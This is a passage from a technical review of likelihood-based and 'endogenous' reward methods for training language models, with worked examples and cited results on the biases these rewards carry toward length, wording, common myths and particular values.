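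The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two prompts for the verdict, but the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. He et al. call the verdict an external reward because the task is easy to check, although the verdict still comes from the model. This reward resembles the generative verifier, which Li et al. consider a special case of the endogenous reward. Under that classification, the result favors the special case over the general method.

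### Better answers without training

Sampling can also sharpen a model without changing its parameters. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) draw responses from a base model's distribution raised to a power, which makes likely responses even more likely. Training on a log-likelihood reward with a penalty aims for the same kind of distribution. Karan and Du report gains close to those from reinforcement learning with correct-answer rewards.

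Sampling in this way differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model opens with A 55% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, and opens with B 45% of the time and then always continues the same way. Squaring the probabilities of the opening tokens and rescaling raises A to 60%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead raises B to about 87%, because the single response that opens with B has a probability of 45%, while each of the ten that open with A has 5.5%. Sharpening whole responses takes account of where an opening leads, much as a Q-function does, but sampling this way requires a lot of extra computation for every answer.

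These results are among the best evidence for Li and colleagues' broader idea. The gains come without any training, so they can't be a side effect of GRPO's clipping. They suggest that a base model's likelihoods for whole responses contain information about quality that ordinary sampling doesn't use. A proponent can fairly describe that information as a reward.

But the method needs only the likelihoods, so it doesn't support the soft values in the endogenous reward. It also can't rule out contamination, since a memorized solution would have a high likelihood too. Wording still affects the ranking, since B would rank above A even if A's ten continuations were ten phrasings of the correct answer.

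### The likelihood of a known answer

Some methods with similar names use a different kind of likelihood. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues have a model write out its reasoning and then measure how likely it is to give the reference answer:

reward = log π(reference answer | prompt, reasoning)

Suppose the correct answer is 42. One line of reasoning makes the model 60% likely to answer 42, and another makes it 90% likely to answer 41 and 5% likely to answer 42. If the reward is the natural log of the probability of the correct answer, the first gets a higher reward (−0.51) than the second (−3.00). A reward for confidence could be higher for the second, because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

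The researchers tested this reward on two small instruction-tuned models and compared it with the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model always picks its most likely token.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Reward of 1 or 0 | Log-probability of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
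| Qwen 3B, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 3B, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 37.9 |

The two rewards do about equally well here, but the log-probability reward does worse with ordinary random sampling. For example, Qwen scores 44.2% on MATH with the log-probability reward and 55.4% with the other. The researchers attribute this to smoother predictions. The log-probability reward severely penalizes a model for being confident and wrong, so the model learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer.

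On long answers, such as proofs, the method did no better than fine-tuning directly on the reference answers. The models almost stopped reasoning before answering. Llama's average reasoning on proofs fell from 474 tokens to 9. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse.

These experiments show that a language model's likelihoods can be an effective training signal if the dataset supplies the right answer. They don't support the claim that the model already contains the reward, because the right answer comes from the dataset.

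## Which biases the reward carries over from the model

Li and colleagues warn of self-reinforcing biases, meaning that a model trained on its own reward could reward itself for false or harmful responses that fit patterns in its training text. They suggest occasional feedback from people or fixed rules to correct this, while keeping the endogenous reward as the main signal.

The warning resembles their objection that AI judges pass on stylistic biases. But the endogenous reward can pass them on too, because in their proposed distillation method the teacher's logits reflect its style as well as its knowledge. Training a model on its own reward also loses the benefit of a separate judge, which may catch some of the model's mistakes because it doesn't make all the same ones. With equal token weights, the endogenous reward is highest for the response the model is already most likely to give,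 so it can't catch a mistake that the model favors.

The reward can favor common claims, short responses, common wordings and particular values, each for a different reason.

### Common claims

A response makes a claim in particular words, so its log-likelihood has two parts:

log P(response | prompt) = log P(claim | prompt) + log P(wording | claim, prompt)

The first part depends on how often the training text makes the claim in similar contexts, so it favors any myth that people repeat more often than they correct. But if a model is asked whether people use only a tenth of their brains, and it answers correctly 60% of the time and repeats the myth 40% of the time, the first part favors the correct answer by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points.

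The second part can easily outweigh the first. Suppose the correct response uses a wording that makes up 0.1% of the model's correct answers, while the myth is a stock phrase that makes up 10% of its wrong ones. The second part is then log(100), or 4.61 points, higher for the myth. At α = 1, the myth therefore scores 4.2 points higher overall, even though the model usually answers the question correctly.

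Between two long responses, the wording part can differ by tens of points. The claim part rarely differs by more than a few, since even odds of 99 to 1 amount to a difference of only 4.6 points. RM-Bench's chat pairs can differ by a single word, so most of the wording part cancels. This may help explain why EndoRM did much better on them than on math and code.

The reward favors common phrases as well as common claims. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found that searching for a language model's most likely continuation tends to produce bland, repetitive text. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more likely. Token probabilities varied much more in human-written text, with frequent dips where the writer chose a less predictable word. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* describes a similar drift toward formulaic writing in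 models trained on their own log-probabilities.

### Short responses

Stahlberg and Byrne found an extreme case of the log-likelihood's bias toward short text in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019). They built a search method that always finds a translation model's most likely output. For more than half of their test sentences, that output was empty. Ordinary search methods had hidden the problem because they failed to find these empty outputs.

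The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a model ends its response immediately for one prompt in 10,000, which gives the empty response a log-likelihood of −9.2. A good 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a log-likelihood of −30. With equal token weights, the endogenous reward scores the empty response almost 21 points higher.

EndoRM's position weights reduce this problem. With the weights that Li and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, and ignoring the soft values, the good answer scores about −6.0 and beats the empty response. But a two-token reply with a log-probability of −1 per token scores −1.95 and beats both.

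Averaging over tokens removes the direct penalty on length but can reward padding. If a 20-token answer has an average log-probability of −1, adding 20 predictable tokens that restate the question, at −0.1 each, lowers the total from −20 to −22 but raises the average from −1 to −0.55. Other scores need a length penalty instead. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a method called DICE adds one to DPO's implicit reward.

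Preference training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five trained reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a wordier correct one. The wordy answers averaged 477 words, while the others averaged 171 to 184. An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than guessing when the lengths were similar but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

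Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. A conventional reward model computes its score from a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the network. They found the direction in which the hidden states of wordy and concise answers differed, and removed it before the model computed its score. On new math problems, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy in choosing the best of 64 answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method doesn't transfer directly to the endogenous reward, which adds up a number from every position in the response instead of using a single scoring layer.

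### One meaning in many wordings

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues study how wording affects rewards. They compare explicit reward models, which apply a scoring layer to the hidden state of the whole response, with implicit ones, which use DPO's log-probability ratio. Both start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss, so they differ only in how they compute the reward.

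In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement in one of four phrasings, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected responses expressed disagreement in one of four others. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these perfectly. The researchers then tested new wordings with the same meanings, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

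Their explanation starts from the fact that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising one token lowers others. Suppose training raises the probability of token y while the hidden states stay fixed. The log-probability of another token z in the same context then changes in proportion to

−π(y) − π(z) + Σ π(v)²

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For y itself, one adds 1 to this expression. If the model gives "yes" 50%, "sure" 40% and "no" 10%, the sum is 0.42. A small step that raises the log-probability of "yes" by 0.42 units lowers that of "sure" by 0.48 and that of "no" by 0.18. The synonym loses more than the opposite answer because it was the stronger competitor for the same place in the sentence.

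In an explicit reward model with fixed hidden states, the change in a response's reward depends only on how similar its hidden state is to those of the training responses. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so raising the reward for "yes" usually raises it for "sure" too. Razin and colleagues prove, for one-token responses, that if neither of two tokens appears as a response in the training data, an implicit reward model never learns to prefer one over the other, but an explicit one can.

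They also trained both kinds of reward model on two real datasets, starting from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
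| Math (RewardMATH) | Held-out math | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math (RewardMATH) | Math from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models do worse than the explicit models on new wordings, and the gap is largest on math problems from another benchmark. But after training on chat, the implicit models do better on math and code by almost 10 points. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The result suggests that rewards computed from token probabilities can work better when the subject differs from the training data.

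Other researchers had suggested a different reason for the gap. An implicit reward model is also a language model, so raising the reward of correct responses makes it more likely to generate them. The implicit model might therefore be harder to train if generating a correct response is harder than recognizing one. Razin and colleagues tested this idea with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%, yet never generated a valid route.

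They also prove that an implicit model can score correct responses above incorrect ones without becoming much better at writing them. It can score every correct response at least δ points above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.23 points requires at most a tenfold increase. If the reference model produces a correct response once in a billion attempts, the implicit model can achieve that lead while producing one only once in 100 million.

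All these reward models were trained on preferences, but the endogenous reward needs no such training, so the 2% result doesn't apply to it. That result comes from training on just eight sentences, whereas pretraining covers vastly more wordings. Next-token training makes the same kind of update, but if the training text uses "sure" 40% of the time, the updates that raise the probability of "sure" balance those that lower it, and a well-trained model's probabilities end up close to the frequencies in the text. Paraphrasing a response should therefore not reverse the endogenous reward's judgment, but the score still depends on how common the new wording is.

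Two other results from the study are more relevant to Li and colleagues' method. The gap between explicit and implicit models remained when the implicit ones used no reference model, so subtracting a reference doesn't cause it. The researchers also trained generative verifiers, which handled paraphrases about as well as the explicit models did. A verifier's score always comes from the same word, however the response is phrased, which favors it over EndoRM.

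### Values

Many questions have no correct answer, and for these a likelihood score favors whatever answer the training text makes most likely. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

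When the question asked for something good, the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than the Llama-based models did. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the differences reversed. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about individual goals. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

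Christian and colleagues then found the same differences between the log-probabilities of a Gemma and a Llama model, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. For one-word responses, ranking by log-probability is the same as ranking by the endogenous reward, so the experiment directly measures the values in that reward, even in models without preference training. It shows that two base models can contain noticeably different rewards, which makes it harder to claim that all language models learn one general reward.

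Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem. The researchers compared every pairing of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they studied, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairs, the Llama model leaned more toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model toward "Love", and the gap generally grew with size. (They weighted each log-probability difference by the word's average probability under the two models. Otherwise, meaningless tokens that neither model would ever write could get the largest differences.)

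To see how much preference training changes these values, the researchers trained reward models from a Gemma and a Llama model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to close most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others after that much training. The gap between two public reward models was still large after training on more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text.

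Trained reward models therefore have this problem too, but usually to a lesser degree, because preference training moves them away from the base model's values. A base model's endogenous reward has no such correction.

Fein and colleagues measured whether reward models give higher scores to text that is typical of a particular language model. For each response, they compared its likelihood under that language model with its median likelihood under nine others. The correlation with the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They estimate that this style accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the reward models rank responses on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases. By contrast, when all tokens have equal weight, the endogenous reward ranks responses entirely by their likelihood under one language model.

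Preference training can also add or strengthen biases. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Removing a direction from the hidden state reduced the bias against doubt, but it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as reducing agreement with correct ones.

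The endogenous reward could have similar faults, because a user's mistaken suggestion is part of the prompt and changes the probability of everything that follows. The experiments didn't test this, so they don't show whether an untrained score would do better or worse.

### Prompts and outside feedback

Prompting is the easiest remedy. An instruction to answer as a medical researcher should make common myths less likely, and EndoRM's results with prompts for different fields show that such instructions can strongly affect its rankings. But a developer has to know about a bias to write a prompt against it. The difference between Gemma and Llama appeared across 54 versions of the question, so small changes in phrasing are unlikely to remove it, although none of these versions was written to remove it.

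Different wordings of a claim compete for probability whatever the prompt. Asking the model for a verdict avoids this problem and the penalty on long responses. It doesn't remove biases in claims or values, since a model that has learned a myth may also say "Yes" when asked whether the myth is true.

Outside feedback can correct false claims and unwanted values, but Li and colleagues want it to be sparse, which makes it weak. In the earlier example, the myth scored 4.2 points more than the correct answer. A reviewer who checks only 1% of responses would have to subtract more than 420 points from every myth they find to make the correct answer score higher on average. Penalties this large and rare could make training erratic. Rule-based checks can cover every response with little computation, but they work best for math and code, and no comparable test exists for values or most open-ended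 writing.

Smaller corrections could be enough if they also affect responses similar to the checked ones. Conventional reward models are designed to generalize this way, so a developer who relied on such corrections might end up training the kind of reward model that Li and colleagues hope to make unnecessary.

Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to reduce one difference in values between two models, which would cost $10,000 to $70,000 at the 10 to 70 cents per annotated pair reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Feedback aimed at a known bias might require far fewer comparisons, and the endogenous reward could still save money by handling the cases it already ranks well. Li and colleagues report no experiment that combines the endogenous reward with such feedback.
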